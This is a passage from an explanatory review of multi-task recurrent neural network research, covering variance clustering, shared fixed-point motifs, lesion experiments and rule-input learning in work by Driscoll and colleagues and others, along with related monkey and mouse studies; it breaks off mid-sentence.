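The main network has 128 softplus units. Driscoll and colleagues trained it on all fifteen tasks in random order, with the strongest penalties on activity and weights that still let it exceed 80% on every task. They then switched off the noise and ran each task with many different stimuli. For every unit and task period, they computed how much the unit's activity varied across stimuli, then divided that variation by the unit's largest variation in any task period.

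This gives a matrix with one row per task period and one column per unit. Suppose a unit's variance is 0.01 in the stimulus period of MemoryPro, 0.10 in the memory period and 0.05 in the response period. If its variance doesn't exceed 0.10 in any other task, its entries for these periods are 0.1, 1 and 0.5.

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues averaged each unit's variance over the whole trial to find the main clusters in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. A unit that holds a memory and a unit that drives the response can have the same average. Splitting the trial into periods distinguishes them and fits the fixed-point analysis, which treats each period separately.

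Driscoll and colleagues sorted the rows and columns with Ward's method, which starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variance within groups. The merges form a tree, which they cut into clusters at the height with the highest silhouette score. This produced unit clusters labelled a to z, with about five units in each. They chose a tree over a flat set of groups because the structure looked nested. The first split separated stimulus computations from response computations, and later splits made finer distinctions, such as between stimuli that call for a response towards them (pro) and those that call for a response away from them (anti).

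The sorted matrix has clear blocks, in which a group of units varies strongly during task periods with similar requirements. Response periods, for instance, fall into two blocks, each with different units. One block contains tasks in which the network must react as soon as a stimulus arrives, so it cannot prepare a direction in advance, and the other contains tasks in which it responds from memory.

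Like overlapping subspaces, a block suggests a shared motif without establishing one.

### Do the blocks come from learning?

Tanner and colleagues found that groups of correlated units can exist before training, so the blocks might reflect the inputs more than what the network learned. Driscoll and colleagues tested this with three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings. The settings included ordinary and gated networks, three activation functions (softplus, tanh and rectified tanh), two kinds of initial weights and different network sizes.

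The matrices' columns represent units, which don't correspond from one network to another, so the researchers compared the networks using the rows, which represent task periods shared by all of them. For each network, they computed the correlation between every pair of rows, which shows how similar two task periods are in the units they use. They then correlated the resulting list of 1,176 correlations with the same list from other networks.

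Trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained ones. Untrained networks receive the same stimuli and rule inputs, so they should show any similarity that comes directly from the inputs. The difference is therefore good evidence that learning adds to the structure and that networks with different designs learn similar relations between tasks, though it doesn't show that learning produced every block.

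The settings affected how sparse the matrix was. Driscoll and colleagues measured sparsity as the fraction of entries below 15% of the unit's maximum. Matrices were sparse in networks with non-negative units but not in tanh networks, although task periods were related in much the same way in both.

Their explanation is that motifs that might interfere with each other need perpendicular sets of directions in state space. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. When no unit can go below zero, none of these products can be negative, so the patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Tanh units can go negative, so two patterns can be perpendicular even if they use the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The argument is exact for activity itself, but memory often depends on variation around an average, which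 can go up or down even in a non-negative unit. The penalty on activity supports the argument because it discourages the high average that such variation would need.

This doesn't sit easily with the earlier result for rectified tanh. Rectified-tanh networks are among the sparse ones here, but most of the tanh and rectified-tanh networks that Yang and colleagues counted had only two clusters. The two findings may be compatible because they measure different things:

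- A matrix can be sparse without clusters. If each unit varies in its own arbitrary handful of task periods, most entries are near zero but no two units belong together.
- A unit that varies only in the response period of every task has many near-zero entries when each period has its own row. If one averages over whole trials, it seems to take part equally in everything.

The networks also differed, since all the rectified-tanh networks in the earlier count were gated because none of the ordinary ones had learned all twenty tasks. Applying both measures to the same networks would show which difference matters. Tolmachev and Engel's sigmoid networks, which are non-negative and level off like rectified tanh, give some evidence that non-negativity causes sparsity. The number of clusters probably depends on more than non-negativity.

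### Two kinds of shared memory

Driscoll and colleagues used the matrix to pick pairs of task periods from the same block, then tracked the fixed points while interpolating between each pair's rule inputs.

Two of the tasks require the network to categorize directions as below or above 180 degrees. In both, one stimulus appears and disappears before a second appears. In ReactCategoryPro, the network must respond towards the second stimulus if the two are in the same category, while in ReactCategoryAnti it must do so if they are in different categories. For example, after stimuli at 60 and 200 degrees, it should not respond in ReactCategoryPro but should respond towards 200 degrees in ReactCategoryAnti.

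Between the stimuli, the network only needs to store the category. Driscoll and colleagues found two point attractors in the memory period, one for each category, and both tasks shared them. The network did not keep the exact angle. Single-task networks show the same distinction between discrete and continuous memory, but here one network contains both kinds and uses whichever suits the task.

In tasks that require the network to remember the angle itself, the fixed points form a ring. Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between IntegrationModality1 and IntegrationModality2, two tasks in which the network compares the strengths of two successive stimuli, and found a ring throughout the interpolation. They describe this ring as shared by several such tasks.

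In these two tasks, the network has to remember the first stimulus's strength as well as its angle, so a ring of fixed points can't be the whole memory. In the versions with a distracting modality, Driscoll and colleagues describe a plane of fixed points, which can hold both. Each ring in that plane consists of all the states that represent the same strength. The number of memory motifs in the network depends partly on whether one counts the ring and the plane separately.

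### Starting from a nearby state

The rule input is on for the whole context period, so the network's state already depends on the task when the stimulus arrives. Driscoll and colleagues tested whether this affects the network's response to the stimulus. For pairs of tasks given the same stimulus, they compared the distance between the two states just before the stimulus appeared with the angle between the two trajectories one time step afterwards.

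For pairs of tasks with similar stimulus computations, the network's states started closer together and moved in more similar directions. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that the network shares a motif between tasks by putting its state in the same region, where the same fixed points govern its motion. However, similarity varied continuously across the pairs rather than dividing them into a similar group and a dissimilar one. Some tasks may therefore have much in common without sharing exactly the same fixed points, and a criterion that allows only "shared" or "distinct" will miss this.

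In some networks, the starting state also changed how strongly the stimulus affected the network. For the standard update, a small change du in the input changes the next state by

g S W_in du

where S again holds the slopes of the activation functions. A softplus unit with a summed input of −2 has a slope of 0.12, while one at +1 has a slope of 0.73. If the rule input moves a unit from the first value to the second, the same stimulus has about six times as much effect on it. Driscoll and colleagues found larger responses to modality 1 in tasks that depend on modality 1, and likewise for modality 2. Mante and colleagues' network let both signals in equally and selected between them as the state settled, so these networks have an additional way to favour the relevant signal.

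### A shared decision boundary

During the first stimulus, both category tasks also require the network to decide which side of 180 degrees the stimulus is on. Stimuli at 170 and 190 degrees are almost the same input, but the network must end up at a different attractor for each.

The starting states for the two tasks were close together, and the trajectories had similar directions. In five networks with different random seeds, the principal components of one task captured much of the variance in the other. Driscoll and colleagues then held a stimulus constant and gradually changed the rule input from one task to the other. Both stable and unstable fixed points shifted smoothly between the tasks.

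They focused mainly on the unstable fixed point closest to the state at the end of the stimulus period. Its unstable direction pointed along the trajectories and was roughly perpendicular to the category boundary, so the state near it moves away from the boundary. As the rule input changed, this point moved smoothly and stayed unstable, and the largest real part among its eigenvalues remained consistent at every step. They conclude that both tasks use the same unstable point to separate the categories.

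Driscoll and colleagues usually followed the closest fixed point of any kind, but for this pair they followed the unstable point because it seemed more relevant to the decision. This choice could bias the result, but the closest fixed point, which was stable, was also shared.

Until the second stimulus appears, the two tasks differ only in their rule input, so a network would gain nothing by building two boundaries. This makes the finding less surprising, but it is still informative because the rule inputs don't indicate that the tasks are related.

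### A pair with different motifs

Driscoll and colleagues chose DelayAnti and ReactPro as contrasting tasks. In DelayAnti, the stimulus stays on, and the network must stay silent until a signal, then respond in the opposite direction. In ReactPro, it must respond towards the stimulus immediately. For a stimulus at 60 degrees, the correct response is at 240 degrees in DelayAnti and at 60 degrees in ReactPro.

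| During the stimulus | The two category tasks | DelayAnti and ReactPro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Close together | Far apart |
| Initial directions of motion | Similar | Not aligned |
| Variance captured by the other task's components | Much of it | Little of it |
| Relevant fixed point between the rule inputs | Moves smoothly | Makes a large jump |
| Its stability | Stays the same | Changes on the way |

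Between the rule inputs for DelayAnti and ReactPro, the relevant fixed point made one large jump instead of moving continuously, and its largest eigenvalue crossed 1, the limit of stability. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that different stable fixed points govern the two tasks.

At each step, the jump and the eigenvalues both come from whichever fixed point lies closest to the final state, so they are not independent evidence. If the state switches from one existing point to another, the position and the eigenvalues can both change abruptly without any bifurcation, much as the relevant point jumped in the one-unit example with two input biases. The separate subspaces are more helpful because they don't depend on picking a point, and they also recurred in five networks.

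The pair is a useful control because it shows that tasks don't share fixed points merely because they belong to the same network. But it is an extreme case. The tasks differ in both the direction and the timing of the response, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference separates them. A pair such as DelayAnti and DelayPro, which differ only in direction, would avoid this problem. Each comparison also tested only one straight path, so another path might still connect the two motifs.

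### Tasks with a motif of their own

Some rows of the variance matrix did not group with any others. ReactAnti had a cluster of task periods to itself, as did ReactMatch2Sample, in which the network responds if two stimuli have the same direction, and ReactNonMatch2Sample, in which it responds if they are opposite. The same tasks tended to be separate from the rest across the 48 settings.

ReactAnti has only one period after the context, so the whole task is separate. The two matching tasks also have a first stimulus and a memory period. Their isolation applies to their unique period, so they may still share a memory with other tasks.

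ReactAnti may need its own motif because the network must reverse a direction and release the response in the same movement. DelayAnti also reverses a direction, but it keeps the output silent while doing so, and ReactPro responds at once but without a reversal. This explanation is a guess, and the matrix can't confirm it, because low similarity between rows shows only that the tasks depend on different combinations of units. Driscoll and colleagues say only that these computations are so distinct that reuse is unlikely.

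### What a lesion does to the fixed points

The lesions in the twenty-task study made related tasks fail together, but the reason was unclear. Driscoll and colleagues repeated the experiment with clusters from the variance matrix and then searched the damaged network for fixed points, using the same inputs as before.

They first removed cluster c, whose units vary strongly in the response periods of tasks with a delayed response. Without these units, the fixed points in the stimulus periods of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti stayed in nearly the same places, and the state moved towards them almost as before. But in the response period, the fixed points barely turned towards the directions that the readout uses.

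This explains why the damaged network fails. It can still encode the stimulus direction, but if the ring's tilt stays near zero, so does the output, whatever the stored angle. In nine of the fifteen tasks, the network must wait for a separate signal before responding, and the lesion impaired performance only in tasks of this kind. The ring doesn't need to tilt in tasks where the network responds immediately.

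Removing cluster f, which varies during anti stimuli, changed the fixed points of MemoryAnti but hardly changed those of MemoryPro in any period. The two tasks encode the stimulus differently but then store it in the same way, so a network can lose the ability to reverse a direction and still keep the memory that both tasks use.

Driscoll and colleagues compared the effects of six lesions in this way.

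| Units removed | Fixed points that changed markedly | Fixed points that changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response (c) | MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, response period | The same tasks, stimulus period |
| Anti stimulus (f) | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 (g) | IntegrationModality1 | IntegrationModality2 |
| Modality 2 (k) | IntegrationModality2 | IntegrationModality1 |
| Category memory (t and u) | ReactCategoryPro | IntegrationModality1 |
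| Continuous memory (a and b) | IntegrationModality1 | ReactCategoryPro |

The two modality lesions form a double dissociation, and so do the two memory lesions. The memory lesions matter more for the question of modules. Removing one group of units disrupts memory for categories but not for angles, and removing another group does the reverse, so the two kinds of attractor are separable parts of the network.

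The survival of MemoryPro's fixed points after the anti-stimulus lesion is a real finding, even though the clusters were picked for their low variance in other task periods. That choice guaranteed part of the result, because removing softplus units that are silent in a task period can't move its fixed points. But a unit with low variance may be constantly active rather than silent, and its input may hold other units in place. The penalty on activity discourages such units but doesn't rule them out. Rings are also especially easy to disturb, because their eigenvalue along the curve is close to 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, a constant push of 0.001 per step eventually moves the resting position by 0.1.

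Driscoll and colleagues found such selective damage surprising, because every unit can connect to every other and they had added nothing to the training to encourage modules. It is less surprising given their own account of sparsity, in which penalizing activity and using units whose activity can't go below zero favours separate units for separate motifs.

The turning ring may also occur only in some networks. In the fifteen-task network that Hazelden and Shea-Brown examined, the response period of MemoryPro had only one stable fixed point, so a lesion that impaired the response in that network would need a somewhat different explanation.

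### Few networks and flexible clusters

The fixed-point results come from only three to five networks per condition, though Driscoll and colleagues found them consistent. The fixed-point plots for the two contrasting pairs and all six lesions come from the same 128-unit network. The comparison of 48 settings is much broader, but it covers the variance of units, not fixed points.

*KPFlow* (2025) adds some support from 20 gated networks trained on four tasks, which differed in whether the response was pro or anti and whether it came from memory. The networks reused rings of fixed points across tasks, and the rings of similar tasks were aligned. Ring sharing is therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of a few networks, although four closely related tasks are an easier case than fifteen.

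The boundaries of the clusters are less certain. There is no natural height at which to cut the tree, so Driscoll and colleagues used the silhouette score to set a threshold, which they call arbitrary. For two of the six lesions, they had to combine neighbouring clusters from the same branch. This is reasonable if both clusters contribute to one memory, but it gives the experimenter some freedom to choose the group that produces a clear result. They acknowledge that they haven't established an exact match between clusters of units and dynamical motifs.

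The tasks also limit what the experiment can show. None of them requires a rhythm or a precisely timed response, so the networks did not need limit cycles, the repeating trajectories that networks often use for rhythm and timing tasks. The inputs were constant apart from noise, and tracking a changing input might involve dynamics that fixed points describe poorly.

The tasks were built by combining a few requirements: remembering, reversing, categorising, comparing and waiting. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the networks are modular. The experiment shows that networks can learn, through ordinary training, the parts from which someone assembled a set of tasks. It doesn't show whether they would find parts in tasks without such an obvious structure.

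In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Dean Buonomano, who was not on the team, calls the general idea of reuse unsurprising but its demonstration in recurrent networks novel. Kanaka Rajan, also outside the team, notes that the role of motifs learned in specific tasks may be unclear when an animal isn't doing a task.

### Tracing small disturbances through a trial

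Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, checked the groups of tasks with a measure that doesn't require finding fixed points. The idea is to disturb the state slightly at one step and see where the disturbance ends up. The product of the Jacobians along the trajectory gives the answer:

P(t, s) = J(t−1) J(t−2) … J(s)

The disturbance enters at step s, and one measures its effect at a later step t. Two task periods are similar if disturbances spread through them in similar ways.

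Perturbing a system can reveal differences that don't appear in its activity. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x + cy and y becomes 0.5y, and the system starts at (1, 0). Since y stays at zero, x falls through 0.9, 0.81 and so on for any value of c. The eigenvalues are also 0.9 and 0.5 for any c, so neither they nor the activity show whether information passes from y to x. Adding 1 to y does show this. If c is 0, x doesn't respond, but if c is 0.4, x is 0.4 higher after one step and 0.56 higher after two than it would have been otherwise.

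Hazelden applied the measure to a 256-unit network trained on the fifteen tasks and tested how well it picked out pairs of task periods that earlier work had assigned to the same motif. The test covered 1,106 pairs, each drawn from two different tasks. A score of 1 means that every same-motif pair ranks above every other pair, and 0.5 is chance. With the same number of trials for each measure, the disturbance measure scored 0.920, task variance 0.941 and the covariance of activity 0.852. A measure based only on how much disturbances grow or shrink scored 0.785.

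A quite different method recovers much the same groups. This supports the grouping, but the timing of the tasks accounts for much of the agreement. When Hazelden shuffled the motif labels only within each kind of task period, the score still averaged 0.812. About three-quarters of the improvement over chance therefore comes from distinctions such as stimulus versus memory, which any sensible measure would detect. The rest of the improvement is statistically clear (p = 0.0002) but smaller than the overall score suggests.

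The two category tasks, which Driscoll and colleagues had used as a main example of sharing, notably failed to share their dynamics fully. Disturbances could grow and shrink by almost the same amounts in both tasks, but in substantially different directions. The two results may be compatible, because they come from different networks and two tasks could use the same attractors but route disturbances differently once the second stimulus arrives. Even so, the category motif may not be shared in every respect. Hazelden found that memory for continuous quantities and the integration of stimuli were among the most stable motifs across networks.

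The same analysis shows that training creates the memory pathways. After training, 35% of the response lasted over long intervals in MemoryPro and under 2% in ReactPro, compared with about 0.05% in both before training.

### Economic choices

All these results come from one family of tasks. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, provide a check outside it. They trained 20 networks to choose between goods, such as different kinds of juice offered to a monkey, each with its own value per unit. The networks had to learn these values from the rewards they received. The five tasks were:

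- standard: choose between two goods offered in different quantities;
- risky: the same, but each offer pays out only with a stated probability;
- bundles: choose between two pairs of goods;
- ternary: choose among three goods;
- sequential: choose between two goods offered one after the other, with a delay between them.

The networks differ from the earlier ones in architecture and training. Each has 256 ReLU units, of which 80% can only excite other units and 20% can only inhibit them. Battista and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, so they learned by trial and error, without a target output to copy.

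The excitatory and inhibitory units were clustered separately by how much each unit's activity varied in each task while the offers were present. All 20 networks had a cluster of units that varied in every task and other clusters that varied mainly in one or two tasks. In a representative network, one of these specialised clusters varied mainly in the ternary task and another in the sequential task.

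Battista and colleagues lesioned the clusters in that network and found a double dissociation. Removing the sequential cluster impaired the sequential task and left the others largely intact, while removing the ternary cluster selectively impaired the ternary task. Removing the shared cluster severely impaired performance on all five tasks.

The division makes sense because only the sequential task needs a memory for an offer that is no longer present, and only the ternary task involves a third option. Network activity showed the same pattern. During the rule-cue period, before any offer appeared, activity in the other four tasks occupied largely overlapping subspaces, while activity in the sequential task was nearly perpendicular to them. During the choice, activity spread over about three dimensions in the ternary task and about two in the others.

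This is evidence that a mixture of shared and specialised units doesn't depend on circular stimuli, supervised training or the particular tasks of the earlier studies. But the tasks are again closely related, and sharing is almost unavoidable when one task contains another. The standard task is the risky task with both probabilities set to 1, so a network that can do the risky task can already do the standard one. Battista and colleagues confirmed something like this with networks trained on a single task. Networks that had learned the ternary task could do the standard and risky tasks without further training, while those that had learned only the standard task failed at the sequential one.

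The study also includes no fixed-point analysis, so it can't show whether the tasks share dynamical motifs in the sense used by Driscoll and colleagues. The nearest equivalent is a pattern in the recurrent weights. Excitatory units that favour one option drive inhibitory units, which suppress the excitatory units for the competing option, so the stronger option wins. Battista and colleagues found this pattern in all five tasks, averaging over the 20 networks. However, they grouped the units by function separately for each task, so the result shows that every task relies on the same kind of competition, but not necessarily between the same units.

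Battista and colleagues also tested whether learning earlier tasks helps with later ones. Networks that first learned the standard task needed fewer trials to learn the ternary, bundles or sequential task than networks that started from scratch, and networks that had also learned the risky task needed even fewer. The researchers attribute this to the reuse of learned components. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, since the networks typically learned first to wait for the response period, then to choose at random, and only after that to choose by value. A network that has already learned one task can skip the first two stages of the next. All the weights could change during the new training, so faster learning alone doesn't show which components the network kept.

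## Learning a new task by changing only its input

If dynamical motifs are modules, a network that can remember a direction and can also reverse one should be able to combine the two operations in a new task. Its recurrent weights would already support both operations, so only the rule input would have to change.

### Adding and subtracting rules

The researchers who trained the twenty-task networks in 2019 first tried this without any extra training. They turned on several rule inputs at once, some at +1 and some at −1, to see whether the rules for other tasks could replace a task's own rule. For Dly Anti, which requires a response opposite to a remembered stimulus, they used

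Anti + (Dly Go − Go)

As with the task vectors, the difference should represent the memory requirement, so adding it to Anti should add that requirement. The 40 networks typically performed Dly Anti well with this combination as input, but not with Anti alone or Anti + Dly Go.

For Ctx Dly DM 1, the best combination was Ctx Dly DM 2 + (Ctx DM 1 − Ctx DM 2), in which the difference switches the relevant modality. The approach failed for the matching tasks. DMC requires a response if two stimuli belong to the same category, and DMS requires one if they have the same direction. Adding the difference DNMS − DNMC should change the comparison from categories to directions, but the networks could not perform DMS when given DMC + (DNMS − DNMC).

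The successful combinations work because a rule input adds a fixed amount to each unit's summed input. Suppose that for one unit this amount is 0.5 for Go, 0.9 for Dly Go and −0.2 for Anti. The combination Anti + Dly Go − Go then adds −0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the Dly Anti rule also adds about 0.2, and the other units follow the same pattern, the combination has nearly the same effect as the Dly Anti rule. The trained rule weights did show this additive structure.

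These networks had already practised Dly Anti with its own rule input, so only the combined input was new. The result shows that the trained rule weights reflect how the tasks are related, but not that a network can perform a task it never learned.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained 20 networks of 128 ReLU units on Go, Dly Go and Anti, and another 20 on three context-dependent decision tasks. They then trained both groups on Dly Anti or Ctx Dly DM 1. Networks learned much faster when their earlier tasks had components similar to the new one's, so the advantage came from the match between tasks and not from one group being better at learning in general. Networks trained on related tasks could learn the new task even when only the rule weights could change. Networks trained only on the decision tasks also learned Dly Anti this way, but slowly. A preliminary analysis suggested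 that they used units that happened to prefer different directions for the stimulus and the response.

### Freezing all the other weights

Driscoll and colleagues developed this into a stronger test by searching for fixed points before and after the new learning. They first trained a network on some tasks, then froze all its weights and biases and trained only the rule weights for one new task. The new rule weights act as a constant push on each unit:

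h(t+1) = (1 − g) h(t) + g · s( W_rec h(t) + W_stim u_stim(t) + b + w )

Here u_stim contains the fixation and stimulus inputs, W_stim holds their weights, and w holds the new rule weights, one per unit. In a network of 256 units, training adjusts these 256 weights and leaves the 65,536 recurrent weights unchanged. The new rule input is 0 in the old tasks, so this training can't harm the network's performance on them.

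They chose MemoryAnti (their name for Dly Anti) as the new task because each of its periods shares a motif with at least one of the other 14 tasks. They compared four kinds of earlier training, using five networks for each.

| Tasks learned first | Relevant motifs they provide | Learning MemoryAnti through rule weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Reversal and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Reversal and memory | About as fast and as good |
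| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slower and more variable |
| None | None | Slow or unsuccessful |

The most informative comparison is between the two groups that learned two tasks each. Both learned MemoryPro, so they could store a direction and respond from memory. They differed only in whether their other task required a response towards the stimulus or away from it. Once a network had learned DelayAnti and MemoryPro, practice on the other 12 tasks added little.

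The DelayAnti and MemoryPro networks had never learned DelayPro, so they had no DelayPro rule weights to subtract and could not have used the sum from the 2019 experiment. Training had to find a suitable w by gradient descent instead.

### Old motifs and a new one

Driscoll and colleagues then checked whether the networks that learned quickly had reused their motifs. In a network that had learned DelayAnti and MemoryPro, activity during the MemoryAnti stimulus lay in much the same subspace as during the DelayAnti stimulus. The relevant fixed point changed smoothly as they moved the rule input from DelayAnti to MemoryAnti. In the response period, it also changed smoothly as they moved the rule input from MemoryPro to MemoryAnti. By their criterion, the network combined the reversal from DelayAnti with the memory from MemoryPro.

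A network that had learned DelayPro and MemoryPro had not learned a reversal it could reuse. During the stimulus, its activity in MemoryAnti overlapped little with its activity in DelayPro, and the dynamics changed qualitatively between the two rule inputs. It had formed a new anti motif without changing its recurrent weights. This is possible because w, like any rule input, changes the slopes at which the units operate. The anti motif was slow to learn, but the network already had the memory motif it used after the stimulus.

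These analyses use one network for each kind of earlier training and test only straight paths between inputs. The difference in learning speed also supports the interpretation, and measuring it doesn't require finding fixed points.

In another example, a network had learned every task except ContextIntModality2, which requires ignoring modality 1 and comparing the strengths of two successive stimuli in modality 2. It then learned this task by changing only its rule weights. It used the same stimulus fixed point as in ContextIntModality1, shifted to suit the other modality, and stored the first stimulus on the same plane of fixed points.

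### Tasks that learned poorly

To see when the method fails, Driscoll and colleagues held out each of the fifteen tasks in turn and compared the method with training a network on the held-out task from scratch, with all its weights free to change. They compared the two early in training to measure how much existing motifs helped, and late in training to measure how much freezing the weights hurt performance.

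They also predicted which tasks would be difficult to learn. For each period of a task, they used the variance matrix to find the most similar period in any other task, then rated the task by the period with the weakest match. A task with even one unusual period would therefore count as needing its own motif. They averaged the similarities over networks with many different settings, so the prediction didn't depend on the particular networks in the learning test.

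Nearly all tasks benefited early in training. The three tasks with an unusual period, ReactMatch2Sample, ReactNonMatch2Sample and ReactAnti, were also the ones that had differed from the rest in the variance matrix. As predicted, the two matching tasks never reached the performance of full training, but ReactAnti was easy to learn by either method.

ReactMatch2Sample corresponds to DMS, the task that the 2019 networks could not perform from a sum of rules. Both results suggest that deciding whether two directions match requires something that the other tasks don't provide. ReactAnti shows that an unusual pattern of unit activity doesn't always make a task hard to learn. Its new motif may be easy to produce with a constant input, like the new anti motif that some networks produced for MemoryAnti.

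### Would any frozen network do?

The slow learners are a problem for the whole argument, because if a constant input can create a motif that a network never had, learning a task through its input doesn't by itself show that the network recombined modules.

A theoretical result makes the problem more serious. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose weights are random and frozen, so that training can change only each unit's bias, which is a constant input like w. They proved that, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, a wide enough recurrent network of this kind can approximate any smooth dynamical system in a bounded region over a finite time, even though it has learned no motifs.

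The proof uses the fact that a ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero. A huge random network will contain a small group of units whose weights happen to be close to those of a network that does the task. Giving all the other units sufficiently negative biases leaves only this group active.

But the proof needs a huge network because a random unit is very unlikely to have the right weights. Suppose that weights are uniformly random between −1 and 1 and each must fall within 0.01 of its target. One weight has a 1 in 100 chance of matching, so a unit with ten weights matches on all of them with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Williams and colleagues stress that their proof establishes only existence and overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude. In one experiment, a feedforward network with 32,000 random hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks, using a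 different set of biases for each. On most tasks, it was about as accurate as a fully trained network of the same size.

The units in that network also formed clusters that were selective for particular tasks, although its weights were random. The constant inputs that select the tasks can therefore produce such clusters without any learned recurrent structure.

*Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022) gives a recurrent example. Its networks have fixed, random recurrent weights, and adjusting the baseline input moves them between regimes that each implement a different binary choice. These choices are much simpler than MemoryAnti, but they too require no learned modules.

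The networks without earlier training were also frozen and did badly, but they are a weak control for testing whether MemoryAnti requires an anti motif. Their output weights were untrained too, and they may have had no usable memory. In most of Driscoll and colleagues' networks, each unit begins with a connection only to itself, with a weight of 0.8. With g = 0.2 and a softplus slope below 1, the difference between two states then shrinks by at least 4% per step, whatever the rule weights are. Less than 4% of it remains after the longest memory delay of 80 steps.

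The comparison between the two-task groups is much better evidence, because both groups started with a trained memory and output. Together with the fixed points, it makes reuse the most plausible explanation for fast learning in these networks. A more direct test would be to remove the anti units from a network that knows the other 14 tasks and see whether it then learns MemoryAnti slowly. Shuffling the trained recurrent weights before the second stage would test whether the motifs matter or only the weights' overall size and spread.

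### Why sums of inputs work is still unclear

Even if networks do recombine motifs, Driscoll and colleagues leave open how and why something as simple as a linear combination of inputs recruits a combination of motifs.

Combining rule inputs is not guaranteed to work, because their direct effects on the units add but the resulting fixed points don't add in the same way. In the one-unit memory described earlier, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b), the unit can store one bit when b is 0.3 but not when b is 0.6. Two rule inputs that each add 0.3 to b would therefore preserve the memory when used alone and destroy it when used together.

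The additive structure of the weights partly explains why sums of rules worked in 2019, because the combined input was close to one the network had already been trained on. It doesn't explain why training produces such weights. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the smooth arrangement of the state space is involved. Similar computations occupy nearby regions, so an input between or beyond familiar ones may put the state in a useful region. They regard this as only a start, and any explanation must also account for the matching tasks, where the sums failed.

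Some later models have reusable parts built in. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model with a set of learnable modules, each for one reusable computation. The model infers from a few examples how to combine them in a new task. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, use one system to infer which step of a task is under way and another to carry it out with low-rank recurrent components. Their model learns tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones and generalises quickly to unseen combinations. Both models show that reusable parts help learning, but not that ordinary training produces them.

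### Monkeys combining colour and movement

The nearest parallel in animals is the study by Tafazoli and colleagues, whose three tasks have much the same logic as MemoryAnti. Two monkeys saw an object that varied in colour and shape and reported its category with an eye movement:

- S1: categorise the shape and respond along one diagonal (axis 1);
- C2: categorise the colour and respond along the other diagonal (axis 2);
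- C1: categorise the colour and respond along axis 1.

C1 combines the categorisation from C2 with the responses from S1. The monkeys worked in blocks and were not told which task they were doing. The task changed once they reached about 70% correct. Averaged over the two animals, accuracy was roughly 79% on S1, 81% on C1 and 92% on C2.

The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They trained a classifier to read the colour category from prefrontal activity in C2 and then applied it to C1. It performed above chance from 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, even though the same colour required different eye movements in the two tasks. A classifier for response direction trained on S1 also performed above chance on C1, from 128 milliseconds. During C1, colour information in the shared subspace predicted the later response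 along axis 1, but not along axis 2.

As the monkeys worked out that the task had changed from S1 to C1 (with a block of C2 in between), the shared colour signal grew stronger. The classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% between trials 40 and 110, with chance at 50%. Information about shape, now the irrelevant feature, weakened in prefrontal cortex, whereas Mante and colleagues found the irrelevant motion signal there at nearly full strength.

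The sharing of colour was weaker and later in three of the other four regions and absent in the striatum, whereas all five regions shared the response signal. As with other overlapping subspaces, the transfer doesn't prove that the tasks share a motif.

Tafazoli and colleagues leave the question of whether reuse speeds up learning to future work. The experiment could have tested this, because both monkeys learned C1 last, after S1 and C2, but the recordings began only after training, which took 36 months for one monkey and 60 for the other.

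### Mice reusing a memory

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, looked for reuse within a single task. Mice heard two tones, each high or low, with a one-second delay after each. They then had to lick a spout only if the tones matched. A mouse must remember the first tone during the first delay, but by the second delay it can decide whether to lick and remember that decision. The mice were correct on 76% of trials.

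The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex of four. In both regions, a classifier trained on the first tone could also identify the second. In prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode the remembered tone in the first delay could also decode the upcoming choice in the second delay, and one trained on the choice could decode the tone. Mice performed better when the two memory subspaces overlapped more.

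Part of the overlap may come from an association the mice learned early in training, rather than from a general-purpose memory that can hold different kinds of content. The shared subspace aligned low tones with licking and high tones with not licking. Early in training, the mice heard only pairs that began with a low tone, and a second low tone meant they should lick. Osako and colleagues suggest that this created a lasting association between low tones and reward.

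Unlike the monkey study, this one also found groups of neurons with distinct roles. Prefrontal neurons formed four clusters, including one that mainly carried information about the tones and one that was mainly active in the delays. To test the clusters' roles, the researchers trained recurrent networks to reproduce the recorded activity and silenced the corresponding units. Silencing the tone cluster impaired performance only if done during the tones, and silencing the delay cluster did so only if done late in the delays.

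This double dissociation is in a model of the mouse brain, not in the brain itself. In mice, the researchers used light to suppress excitatory neurons across whole regions, which reduced accuracy at nearly every stage of the trial. Both regions therefore matter for the task, but this result is not evidence for or against separate clusters. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*, published in August 2026, the team plans to inhibit the modules in mice at different points in the task.

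## Networks with separate channels for each task: when modules do not form

In the multi-task networks described so far, all tasks use the same outputs and mostly the same stimulus inputs. When two tasks use the same ring of fixed points, these common channels may be part of the reason. Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, ruled out this explanation by giving each task its own input and output. The tasks then have only the recurrent network in common, so any sharing has to come from its dynamics.

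### Tasks that need different attractors

Their standard network has 100 tanh units and follows the usual update with g = 1. Each task's input delivers pulses of varying size. A pulse lasts five steps, and a gap of 10 to 40 steps follows it. The training error counts only the gaps, when the input is zero. What the output has to do in a gap depends on the task:

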